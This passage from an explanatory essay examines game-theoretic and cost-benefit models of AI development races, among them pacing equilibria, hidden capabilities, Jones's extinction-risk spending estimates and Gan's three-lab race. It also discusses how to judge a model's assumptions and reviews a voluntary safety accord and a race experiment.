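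Added danger prolongs the race when it is the same however far the technology goes. Doubling the hazard also raises it in every year, but shortens the race because the hazard then rises twice as fast. "More danger prolongs the race" is therefore a poor summary of this result. In the first two rows, lasting danger makes firms stop almost three years sooner, since they know they will have to live with whatever they build, so it does not in itself encourage racing.

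### Keeping pace with safety

Firms may also slow down instead of stopping for good. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose any speed from zero to a maximum and change it at any time. The safety threshold rises more slowly than a firm at full speed, and both firms are in danger whenever either is above it. The firms can race at full speed or pace by rising along with the threshold.

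Suppose again that a firm's own progress at full speed adds 30 percent a year to its profit and its rival's takes away 20 percent. Let safety advance at half of full speed, and let the hazard be constant whenever a firm is above the threshold. If both firms start on the threshold, there are three cases:

- If the hazard is below 5 percent a year, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. By racing together instead of pacing, the firms make their profits grow 0.5 × (30 − 20) = 5 percentage points a year faster, which is worth the risk.
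- If the hazard is between 5 and 15 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The firms would both prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone if its rival is going to race regardless.
- If the hazard is above 15 percent, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Slowing down alone costs a firm 0.5 × 30 = 15 percentage points of growth a year. A firm slightly ahead of its rival would accept this to avoid the danger, at least until the rival caught up.

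When the hazard is not constant, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. The cases above cover strategies that depend only on where the firms and the threshold are now. Firms can also threaten to race forever if a rival breaks the pace, but this threat does not sustain pacing when racing together is more profitable.

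A higher hazard favours pacing, even though a pause does not end the danger at once, because safety eventually catches up with firms that wait. But the firms have to expect to survive the wait. With a hazard of 10 percent and a discount rate of 15 percent, two level firms will pause if they are less than about 1.6 years' worth of full-speed progress above the threshold. If they are further above it, they would have to wait more than 3.2 years, and under the pacing strategy they race instead. Pacing may therefore fail if firms try it too late.

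Cooperation between firms can also be unsafe. With the same numbers, Fudenberg and Koh show an equilibrium in which the firms take turns pushing ahead into danger while the other holds back, and both earn more than they would by pacing. What is best for the firms jointly need not be cautious, as was also true for the owner who would freeze one firm and push the other to almost year 15.

### Why faster safety progress may not end racing

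One might expect racing to disappear as the speed of safety progress approaches the firms' maximum speed, since the firms could then be safe at almost no cost. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress does favour pacing, but that a racing equilibrium can survive however small the difference in speed becomes. The table shows the highest danger at which racing is still an equilibrium under two assumptions about the hazard, with the discount rate at 15 percent:

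| Safety speed, as a share of full speed | Hazard is constant above the threshold | Hazard rises from zero with distance above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% a year | 8.8 points per year's worth of progress |
| 90% | 3% a year | 3.0 points |
| 99% | 0.3% a year | 1.7 points |
| Approaching 100% | 0 | 1.5 points |

In the right-hand column, when safety progress nearly keeps pace with the racing firms, they gain very little by racing, but they also rise above the threshold so slowly that they face very little danger for a long time. Racing can remain worthwhile because the danger shrinks along with the gain. In the middle column, crossing the threshold even slightly exposes the firms to the full hazard, so racing is no longer worthwhile once the gain is small enough.

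Racing therefore survives because of an assumption, which is reasonable if a system slightly ahead of safety research is only slightly dangerous. This result is less alarming than it sounds when safety progress is fast, because racing firms would stay close to the threshold for years.

### Hidden capabilities

Firms often have more advanced systems internally than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh extend the model so that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden, and bring neither profit nor danger, until it deploys them after a fixed lag. A firm can then break the agreed pace in secret. With a one-year lag and safety advancing at half speed, it gains half a year's worth of progress before its rival finds out. The rival may then race too, but it never closes the gap because both are moving at full speed.

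In the example with a constant hazard, pacing survives a lag of up to about one year if the hazard is 6 percent, and up to about 5.8 years if it is 10 percent. At 15 percent or more, pacing survives any lag because the danger alone deters cheating. Below 5 percent, pacing fails however short the lag is. Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is just high enough for the firms to prefer pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators who work inside companies, such as the nonprofit METR, could help by revealing progress before deployment.

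Earlier disclosure never hurts in this model, but the model assumes that each firm is certain the other is rational. The earlier result about doubt shows why this assumption matters. If an evaluator reported quickly on a rival's research, cheating on an agreed pace would be harder, but very distrustful firms might wait for each other's reports before slowing down.

### What holds across the models

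The models disagree about danger largely because they make different assumptions about what happens when one player holds back:

| Model | What happens if one player holds back | Does more danger deter racing? |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | The rival deploys at once, with the same risk | No |
| *Racing to Ruin* | The rival sees it and stops, which ends the danger | Yes, if news is fast and the firms trust each other enough |
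| *Racing to Ruin* with lasting risk | The rival stops, but the danger stays at its current level | Only if the danger rises enough with further progress |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | The rival may slow down too, and safety catches up | Yes, unless safety is already too far behind |

Every row is consistent with the conclusion that danger deters a player only to the extent that the player's own restraint would reduce it. This general conclusion is close to a textbook result. The substantive findings are about when restraint reduces the danger, which depends on things people can investigate, such as how quickly a rival would notice a slowdown and whether existing systems would stay dangerous during one.

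A second finding, shared by the two-state game and both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, is that racing and restraint are both stable over some range of danger or trust. Within that range, what each side does depends on what it expects the other to do, so it is incomplete to argue that rivals will race because racing is an equilibrium, or that they will stop because both would prefer to.

None of the models implies that a race that stops will stop in time. The players consider only their own losses. The firms that stop in year 15 act rationally, see each other perfectly and trust each other completely, but they still run an 89 percent risk of catastrophe.

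## Judging a model's numbers

A model can still be useful for estimating the size of an effect when the direction of that effect is already a textbook result. For example, it is obvious that a society should pay something to reduce a danger to everyone's life. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. How much more they should spend depends on the numbers that go into the model.

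A reader can classify each number in a model as measured, assumed, fitted or derived. Measured numbers come from observation, and assumed numbers come from judgement. The modeller chooses fitted numbers to make the model reproduce a target, and gets derived numbers by solving the model. A reader can test how much the derived numbers depend on the assumed ones by changing the assumed numbers, refitting the fitted ones and seeing how far the derived ones move.

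Suppose an adviser to the fishing village has measured that the two boats fish a combined eight days a month and land four crates a day, for a monthly catch of 32 crates. The adviser assumes that an untouched lake would yield 12 crates a day, so each day of fishing must lower the daily yield by one crate to bring it down to 4. On that assumption, a limit of six days would raise the monthly catch to 36 crates. But if an untouched lake would yield only 8 crates a day, each day of fishing lowers the daily yield by half a crate, and the same limit would cut the monthly catch to 30. Both versions reproduce the measured catch exactly, so the match is not evidence that the limit would raise the catch.

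### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma* (journal version 2024), imagines an AI that raises incomes by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society can run it for as long as it likes, then switch it off and keep the higher income. It should keep going as long as

δ × v ≤ g,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 today. A life worth $10 million with 40 years left comes to $250,000 a year, and the average American consumes about $40,000. With g at 10 percent and δ at 1 percent, society should run the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10.

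How soon society stops the AI depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. At a curvature of 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and at 3, a quarter as much. The faster extra income loses its value, the sooner people care more about staying alive than about getting richer. At a curvature of 1, society runs the AI for 40 years, gets 55 times richer and accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction. At 2, it stops after four and a half years and accepts a 4 percent chance of extinction, and at 3 it accepts a 2 percent chance.

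If the yearly danger is 2 percent instead of 1, society should never switch the AI on, whichever of these curvatures is right. Jones calls both danger figures "completely made up" and does not claim to settle whether to stop AI. The result also depends on measured values. In a later paper, Jones puts average consumption at $56,000, which would make v about 4.5. At a danger of 2 percent and a curvature of 1, society would then run the AI for five years and accept a 10 percent chance of extinction, instead of never switching it on.

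In a second version of the model, society decides once whether to adopt AI, and any extinction happens immediately. Without AI, incomes grow by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting for three possible rewards:

| Curvature | Incomes grow 10% a year | Incomes become infinite at once | Incomes grow 10% a year and the death rate halves |
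|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the middle column, even infinite wealth justifies only a limited gamble, because at a curvature of 2 satisfaction has a ceiling, and the average American is already six sevenths of the way to it. Longer lives have no such ceiling in the model, so halving the death rate is worth far more than any amount of money. This result is substantive for anyone who accepts a curvature of 2 or more.

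The evidence for that curvature is weaker than its frequent use in economics suggests. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, points to studies of how the value of a life changes with income, which imply a curvature of only about 0.3 to 0.8. At those values, society in the first version of the model, with a danger of 1 percent a year, would never switch the AI off, even as extinction became almost certain. Jones finds it unappealing that a curvature of 1 or less would justify almost any risk for infinite income, and notes that economists mostly use values above 1. That is a reasonable way to choose an assumption, but it means the caution in the lower rows of the table comes partly from a preference for cautious answers.

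### How much should a society spend on safety?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, begins with a sum that fits on one line. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they judge safety rules, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000

per person. This is more than a year's economic output per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over two decades, it is roughly 5 percent of output a year.

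The $10 million is the best-supported number in the calculation, but agencies use it for small risks to individuals, such as car crashes. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looks instead at US spending on protection from asteroids. By Chevalier's estimate, spending about $3 billion lowered the chance that a strike would wipe out the US population within ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That saves about 4,000 lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each, about a tenth of the figure in Jones's model. Chevalier suggests that people may find extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may be poor at judging very small risks. If the second explanation is right, low spending on asteroids is a mistake and gives no reason to spend little on AI risk.

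The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk for certain. To work out how much to spend, Jones also needs to know how much risk the money would remove, which nobody has measured. In the baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time, and no amount of money can remove more than half of that risk. Spending a year's output on safety would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75 percent. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

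Because these inputs are so uncertain, Jones also solves the model ten million times with numbers drawn at random. For example, the risk ranges from 0 to 2 percent and the removable share from none to all. The best share of output to spend averages 8.1 percent, but it is zero in a third of the runs. The average depends on the ranges Jones assumed, and it rises to 20.7 percent if the risk can be as high as 10 percent. The simulation varies the assumptions thoroughly but adds no evidence about AI.

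Multiplying a model's reported figures together can show whether they are consistent, and those in Jones's March 2025 draft are not. Spending 15.8 percent of output for ten years costs 1.58 years' output, or about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life, so the policy costs about four times as much as its benefit is worth. The draft measures spending in units of ten years' income but the value of a life in units of one year's income, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. With the units matched, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero. A rough recalculation gives the same result for more than four in five of the simulated cases.

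The spending shares that Jones reports are still correct for a risk ten times as large. Spending 15.8 percent of output, the share reported for the baseline risk of 1 percent, is best if AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Spending 8.3 percent, the share reported for a risk of 0.5 percent, is best if the chance is 5 percent. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median answer was also 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. Lashkari warns that such answers may reflect overconfidence and the framing of the questions. The case for very large spending therefore relies on the survey much more than the 1 percent baseline suggests.

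It also relies on what the money buys. The next table keeps the other baseline numbers, with the units matched:

| Share of the removable risk that a year's output would remove | Lowest risk at which any spending pays | Best yearly share of output if the risk is 5% | Best yearly share if the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 7.3% | 0% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 15.8% |
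| 80% | 1.0% | 8.8% | 12.5% |

In the last column, the best share rises from nothing to 15.8 percent and then falls, because very effective safety work needs less money. Even someone who knew the risk exactly would not know whether to spend nothing or about a sixth of the economy without also knowing how effective safety work is. Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, argues that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI down dramatically. If so, most of the cost would be lost growth, which Jones's spending variable does not represent.

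Even without an estimate of how effective a programme is, the one-line sum can show how effective it would have to be to justify its cost. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Spending $100 billion, a sum that Jones called easy to justify in slides from August 2025, is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.003 percentage points, or about one chance in 34,000. The baseline case implies less than half that reduction, but it assumes that the first dollars achieve little more than later ones. In a neglected field, the first serious money may achieve much more. A reader can doubt 8 percent, or any other exact share, and still accept what Jones said in an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school: "the right number is way bigger than anything we’re spending now".

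### A race fitted to its own speed

Gan's race model has a different problem, which is that some of its most striking numbers are inputs. Gan asks how much of the danger in a race comes from competition for a commercial prize and how much from the externality of shared danger. Both are textbook reasons to hurry, so the interesting question is how large each effect is.

Three labs are on the way from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. Each chooses what share of its computing power to put into making its systems more capable. A small fixed share goes to safety research, and customers get the rest. A faster lab reaches its goal sooner and is more likely to win the prize, but leaves less time for safety research. Each lab keeps slowing down until one more month of delay would lower the industry's cumulative hazard by no more than

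3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%.

The 0.25 percent is the cost of waiting a month for future profits, and the 2.5 percent is the gain from a month's lead, which improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. The 3 is there because each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger it adds. A common rule that set one research share for every lab would be based on all the danger. It would leave out the odds of winning, since one of the labs gets the prize in any case. It would slow the labs until a month's delay removed only 0.25 percent.

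Gan reports these outcomes:

| | Reduction in hazard at which labs stop slowing down | Research share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 8.25% | 50% | 75% |
| No contest | 3 × 0.25% = 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| No externality | 0.25% + 2.5% = 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The race takes 18 months and the common rule takes 69. It is tempting to quote this as a finding that racing makes a catastrophe more than ten times as likely, but only half of the comparison is a finding. Marking the numbers shows which half:

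| Number | Kind | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months and a 75% risk at full speed | Assumed | A forecasters' scenario |
| 40% risk after a year's pause | Assumed | The same forecasters' judgement about a safety regime |
| Three labs, a 50% research share and a prize worth half the industry's value | Assumed | Gan |
| Safety research lowers the hazard by about 8% a month | Fitted | Chosen to match the 75% and the 40% |
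| A year's lead multiplies a lab's odds of the prize by 2.5 | Fitted | Chosen to match the 50% research share |
| 69 months and a 6% risk under a common rule | Derived | The solved model |

The forecasters are the AI Futures Project, a research group whose *How to pace the US frontier* describes risk assessment as subjective. None of the numbers in the table measures a real race.

The 69-month figure also depends on Gan's assumption that computing power doubles every six months regardless of what the labs do with it. Over 69 months it grows almost 3,000-fold, which is how labs can finish while putting only 0.06 percent of it into research. The model doesn't cover whether investors would keep paying for that growth while research almost stopped. If the common rule can add no more than a year to the race, the lowest risk it can achieve is 47 percent, which may be a better guide to what a politically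 feasible rule would achieve.

### Why the order of removal matters

In Gan's paper, the share of the risk attributed to the contest depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction that a common rule achieves. If the externality is removed first, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The average over the two orders is 65 percent.

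The answers differ because the two forces multiply. In the formula for the race, the 3 applies to both the labs' gain from the contest and the cost of waiting, so the contest raises the risk most when the externality is also present. Averaging the two orders is a fair way to divide the risk between the forces, but it is only a convention, because neither has a separate share. The more informative finding is that neither force alone comes close to producing the race. Labs put 0.33 percent of their computing power into research without the contest, and 3.1 percent without the externality.

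### The contest as what is left over

The contest's large role follows partly from how Gan fitted it. At a research share of 50 percent, a month's delay removes 8.25 percent of hazard. Waiting costs and the externality explain why labs would pass up a 0.75 percent reduction, and Gan makes the contest just strong enough to explain the other 7.5. The contest is therefore a residual, covering whatever the other two causes leave unexplained. If real labs also hurry because of rivalry with China, pressure from investors or doubts about the danger, the contest in the model would include those effects too.

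If the labs put the chance of catastrophe at 13 percent when it is really 75, they will think a month's delay removes only 0.825 percentage points of hazard, a tenth of the true amount. The contest then has to explain only 0.075 points of this, a hundredth of Gan's figure. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent. Labs that believed those estimates would put more than half of their computing power into research even without a contest.

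The same thing happens if the danger itself is lower. Here Gan refits the model to a range of risks at full speed, always making the labs choose a 50 percent research share:

| Risk of catastrophe at full speed | Share of the reduction due to the contest, if removed first |
|---|---|
| 75% | 91% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 25% | 69% |
| 20% | 58% |
| 15% | 35% |
| About 11.8% | 0% |

At 25 percent, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the reduction if removed first and 20 percent if removed second. The average is 44 percent, so the externality matters more on average. Gan reports this case next to the baseline and says that the contest plays a large role only at the upper end of the range.

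Gan also varies the other inputs one at a time, and the contest's share of the risk reduction, if it is removed first, never falls below 83 percent. Most of these checks are not very demanding, because Gan refits the contest to the same 50 percent research share. A more demanding check lowers the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter without refitting the contest. Labs then put only 8 percent of their computing power into research, and the risk in the race falls from 75 to 49 percent, but the contest still accounts for 86 percent of the reduction. Its share is therefore fairly stable when the risk at full speed is high, but the speed of the race depends heavily on the size of the prize, which nobody has measured.

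### Where nothing fits

In some cases, no strength of contest leads labs to choose a 50 percent research share. If the risk is below about 11.8 percent, they would choose a larger share even without a contest. No strength of contest produces a 50 percent share, either, if a year's pause would leave the risk above about 49 percent or if the race at full speed takes less than about 13 months.

The last case matters because the median forecasts Gan cites for this stretch of AI progress range from 9 to 18 months, and the model doesn't work for part of that range. In a short race, the same total danger is spread over fewer months, so each month spent with a dangerous system is riskier and labs have more reason to get through the period quickly. In a nine-month race, a lab whose rivals chose 50 percent would do better either by slowing almost to a stop or by going as fast as it could. Gan could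 still solve the equation for 50 percent, but the solution would be worse for the labs than any nearby choice.

If Gan keeps the contest at its baseline strength instead of refitting it, a race exists at every length tested. When the race is short, labs then put the maximum of 95 percent into research, and removing the contest still achieves about 91 percent of the reduction. The assumed research share of 50 percent, which was used only to fit the contest, does not hold in a short race.

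### More labs, and labs that share everything

Whether more labs make each lab race harder depends, as noted earlier, on whether the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same or each new lab adds its own. If the total stays the same, each new lab makes the others responsible for less of it. The formulas in the paper give these points at which labs stop slowing down, where a higher figure means a faster race:

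| Labs | Total hazard stays the same | Each lab adds its own hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 7.5% |

With total hazard fixed, going from two labs to three raises the research share from 11 to 50 percent, and a fourth lab takes it to the 95 percent maximum. The overall risk rises from 53 percent with two labs to 81 percent with four, and stays there with five because research is already at its maximum. If each lab instead adds its own hazard, the fourth and fifth labs make the others hurry slightly less, but the overall risk still rises with every lab up to the fifth. The claim about how hard each lab races therefore depends on the hazard assumption, which makes it an assumed result.

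An assumed number can also determine the direction of an effect. When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is large enough compared with a lab's ordinary value, and speed up if it is smaller. With three labs, the threshold is three times that value, exactly what Gan assumed. The baseline therefore gives no reason to expect rivals to either slow down or speed up in response to a slight slowdown, though they do slow down if one lab almost stops.

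The model's most hopeful result is that open source would slow the labs to the pace of the common rule. Gan defines an ideal form of open source, in which every lab publishes its findings immediately and all of them work from a single shared frontier. No lab can then get ahead, so the contest disappears by definition. The externality also disappears, because a lab that does a little more research moves the shared frontier only a third as far as it would move if all three labs did the same. Both the danger and the time saved are then a third as large, so the lab weighs them in the same proportion as the industry would.

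That second step follows from the idea of a single frontier with a little algebra, but it also assumes that labs don't pay for research, which affects them only through danger and timing. If a lab had to pay for research whose benefits all its rivals shared, it would do less research than the common rule requires, as in the textbook case of a public good. Gan treats the result as a benchmark and lists ways real releases differ from it. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start, labs that keep research private again have a reason to hurry, and foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, can read whatever the labs publish.

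## Using a model's conclusion in an argument about the world

A sound result can still mislead people, because they often repeat the conclusion without its conditions. Pfleiderer (2020) describes how this happens in finance and economics in *Chameleons*. He says a model becomes a chameleon when its assumptions have only a dubious connection to the real world but people still apply its conclusions to the economy without enough scrutiny.

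*Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) quotes a passage from an early version that describes the usual course of events. An economist, Q, builds a "bookshelf model", perhaps only to explore what follows from certain assumptions. Others then write that "Q shows that X". This is short for "Q shows that X follows from these assumptions", but some readers take X as a plausible statement about the world. When a sceptic questions the assumptions, X's supporters answer that every model has unrealistic assumptions, or that people should take X seriously until data refute it. Either way, they skip the real-world filter, the ordinary step of asking whether a model's assumptions fit what we already know.

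Pfleiderer also criticises theoretical cherry picking, which means choosing assumptions because they give the wanted result. This is easy to do in the toy model of labs and customers, where each lab chose a safety level of 10/N + v, with N the number of labs and v what customers pay for each unit of safety. Suppose a modeller wants to conclude that five labs are safest, with a safety level of 10 at five labs and 7 at both two and eight. Subtracting 10/N from these targets gives the required values of v: 2 with two labs, 8 with five and 5.75 with eight. The modeller then needs only a story to justify these values, such as that buyers get better at comparing systems until there are about five and then lose track. The story is not absurd and the algebra is correct, but the modeller chose the assumptions to fit the conclusion. Readers can't see this from the finished paper, but they can ask for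 evidence that buyers lose track beyond about five systems.

### False assumptions and untested predictions

Economists' best-known reason to skip the filter comes from Milton Friedman, who argued in a 1953 essay that they should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) quotes his bolder claim that important theories have assumptions that are "wildly inaccurate descriptive representations of reality". One of Friedman's examples was an expert billiards player, whose shots we can predict by assuming that the player solves the equations of motion, though no player does.

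Friedman was right that a false assumption may do no harm, but his argument excuses false assumptions only when the model predicts accurately. Anyone can check a theory of billiards against a thousand shots. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, and nobody could check a model against one that killed everyone. By Friedman's standard, then, unrealistic assumptions in a model of AI extinction are not yet justified.

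Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, reply to Pfleiderer that economists should test doubtful models rigorously "wherever possible" instead of using a filter to reject them in advance. They describe a method for doing so in macroeconomics, where there are decades of data on output and prices. There are no such data for AI catastrophes, so models of them have to be judged mainly by the filter.

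Race models make some predictions that people can check now, such as how labs divide their computing power and whether they slow down when a rival does. But a model that gets these right could still be wrong about greater dangers. In the simplified game between two states, both race if the danger is small, but over a wide middle range they may both race or both pause. A race today could therefore mean that the players think the danger is small, or that they think it is large but expect their rivals to race anyway. News of greater danger might stop the first kind of race but not the second.

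The philosopher Alan Musgrave answered Friedman by separating assumptions according to their function. A simplifying assumption leaves out something that hardly matters. A domain assumption sets the conditions under which a theory applies. A heuristic assumption is a first step that the modeller plans to relax later, as Fudenberg and Koh did in their second paper when they let their two firms choose different speeds. The first and third kinds can be false without harm, but if a domain assumption is false of some situation, the theory does not apply there.

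*Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* uses this distinction to criticise the assumption that 87 percent of industry will escape the effects of climate change because it takes place in "controlled environments". The estimate of low damage depends on this assumption, even though an economist might present it as a simplification. The paper also argues that if the assumption is false, the conclusions must be false too. That goes too far, because a conclusion drawn from a false assumption is unsupported but may still be true.

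Gan's race model has a domain assumption of this kind. It counts danger only until AI surpasses top human experts, on the grounds that an AI still under control at that point could help make its successors safe. If the danger continued after that, the model would leave some of it out, and its estimate of a 6 percent risk under a common rule would be too low.

### When several models agree

A modeller who cannot avoid a false assumption can replace it with a different false assumption and see whether the conclusion still follows. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, argue that economists do this when they rederive a familiar result from slightly different premises. They distinguish three kinds of assumption: substantial assumptions, which describe the mechanism of interest and ought to be realistic; Galilean assumptions, which exclude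 other influences, as when a physicist ignores air resistance; and tractability assumptions, which only make the mathematics solvable.

Paul Krugman's 1991 model shows how industry can gather in one region. Firms want to be near their customers, and workers want to live near the firms, so industry tends to cluster when transport is cheap and large factories have lower unit costs. To avoid modelling a transport industry, Krugman assumed that part of every shipment melts away on the journey, like an iceberg. Later economists replaced the melting with an ordinary transport cost and changed the formula for what consumers want, but industry in the model still clustered. The result therefore seems to depend on the realistic assumption that transport costs something, not on the absurd one about melting.

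When economists added a cost for moving farm goods to Krugman's model, however, industry could stay spread out in cases where the original model had it cluster. Kuorikoski and colleagues attribute this to a real influence that Krugman had left out, rather than to a mathematical accident, so a failed check can also teach us something about the world.

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that agreement between models' results may only reflect "something common among the frameworks". Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that we usually trust some of a model's assumptions more than others, so we have more reason to believe a result if it does not depend on the ones we distrust. But they accept that agreement is not empirical confirmation, and that it would be worthless if the models' shared substantial assumptions had no empirical merit. They mention many biological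 models in which natural selection between groups had no effect. According to the philosopher William Wimsatt, this was because the models all contained the same hidden bias.

Critics also doubt that models are often independent enough for the method to work. The same three philosophers answer this objection in *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (2012). Agreement between models is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose a reader is undecided about a claim and expects any one model to give the right answer 70 percent of the time. If three models support the claim and their errors are independent, the odds in its favour are 0.7³ to 0.3³, or about 13 to 1. If all three depend on one doubtful assumption and would go wrong together, they count as a single model, and the odds are only a little over 2 to 1.

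In all three models of competition compared earlier, two of races and one of a chatbot market, a typical newcomer makes the existing players less careful. The models differ enough that this shared result is some evidence for the conclusion. But in all three, the players compete for a fixed total, either a single prize or a given number of customers. If a new chatbot firm brought its own customers, the existing firms would have as many accidents to prevent as before, and their reason to cut safety would disappear. Finding the same result in more models with a fixed total would not show what happens when newcomers enlarge the market.

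### More firms, riskier race

The UChicago News article about the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues shows how the hedging of a conclusion can vary when it is reported outside the paper. In the headline, competition "may" push firms towards speed, and in the summary of the finding, a high degree of competition "can" make the race riskier. Dziuda then says, without a hedge, "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes", but in the next quotation limits the point to races in which being first brings enormous rewards.

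The article keeps some of the model's conditions and drops others:

| Condition | Is it in the article? | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Being first is worth a great deal | Yes | Firms have less reason to hurry |
| Resources spent on speed cannot go to safety | Yes | Work that helps with both need not suffer in a race |
| A catastrophe harms every firm, in the race or not | Yes | Firms can avoid the harm by staying out or being careful |
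| Firms split a fixed pool of resources | No | Newcomers add resources, which changes how much the risk rises |
| Customers do not pay for safety | No | More firms may mean more safety |
| Danger depends on the share of resources spent on speed, not the amounts | No | Extra resources may help even when there are many firms |
| Firms divide their resources once | No | Firms that can watch one another may slow down or stop |

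The article keeps the conditions that create the race, so it is far from the worst kind of chameleon. But a legislator could easily misunderstand which policy the result applies to. The article describes firms entering the market, while the model divides a fixed pool among more firms, which is more like a government breaking up a large AI company than a start-up arriving with new money. Risk rises in both cases in the small version of the model worked out earlier, so the legislator would be wrong about the size of the effect but not its direction. If customers pay for safety, however, the direction is also in doubt.

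A more careful version, still short enough for a newspaper, would be, "If firms race for one big prize and customers don't reward safety, splitting the same resources among more firms makes the race riskier." This supports an argument that breaking up AI companies could make AI development less safe, which competition authorities might otherwise overlook, but they can't use it to decide how many companies to allow.

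### Will the White House accord slow the race?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for four layers of protection at each signatory. Internal controls monitor the company's models, and an internal team checks those controls. An outside auditor or evaluator then examines the company, and an independent committee of its board reviews the findings. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to discuss safety standards.

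Gan concludes that, in the model, the accord will not slow the race. Each lab in the model chooses only what share of its computing power to use for making systems more capable. The accord does not limit this share or change the prize for winning, so a lab gains as much as before from speeding up.

The accord could still help, even in the model. Gan considers a case where audits lead every lab to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety research instead of 5. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. The labs would offset part of the benefit by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, using all the computing power left after safety work. They would have less reason to wait because, with more safety research under way, another month of delay removes less danger. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety share would reduce the risk to about 4 percent.

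Gan also tests a promise by one lab to slow down. If that lab cut its research share to the level of the common rule, its two rivals would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk would fall to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

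The conclusion about the accord depends on the assumption that audits affect only safety effort. Gan acknowledges that the model does not measure how well the monitoring and oversight work. An auditor might object to a system until the lab fixed a fault, or a board committee might postpone a training run after a bad report. Such delays could matter a great deal, since a common rule that added up to a year to the race could lower the risk to 47 percent in the same model. The companies' regular meetings might also produce a standard that limits speed, though lawyers have warned that such meetings could raise antitrust concerns.

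It would help to know what share of their computing power the signatories put into research before and after September 2026. If the share stayed the same, that would fit Gan's conclusion, but it could also mean that the companies ignored the accord. If it fell at the companies that signed and not at similar ones that did not, that would be evidence against the assumption about audits. The most direct evidence would be a record of what each company did after an unfavourable audit. Outsiders may never see one, because the accord does not require companies to publish the results.

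Experience with earlier promises is little help so far. The 2026 International AI Safety Report points out that researchers know little about the long-term effects of voluntary safety measures. Gan's paper appeared about two months after the accord, too early for any effect to be clear. Anyone who cites the paper should therefore say that the accord "leaves each lab free to choose its speed", which people can check in its text, and not that "a study shows the accord will fail".

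### An experiment on falling behind

Experiments can test whether people behave as race models assume, at least when the stakes are small. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play the role of companies racing in pairs to develop a technology, and analysed the choices of 338 players.

In each round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and earned 1.4 more points that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and nobody knew which round would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 each in a tie. But a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the fraction of that player's moves that were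 unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and neither came true. Players made unsafe moves about as often when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict their moves.

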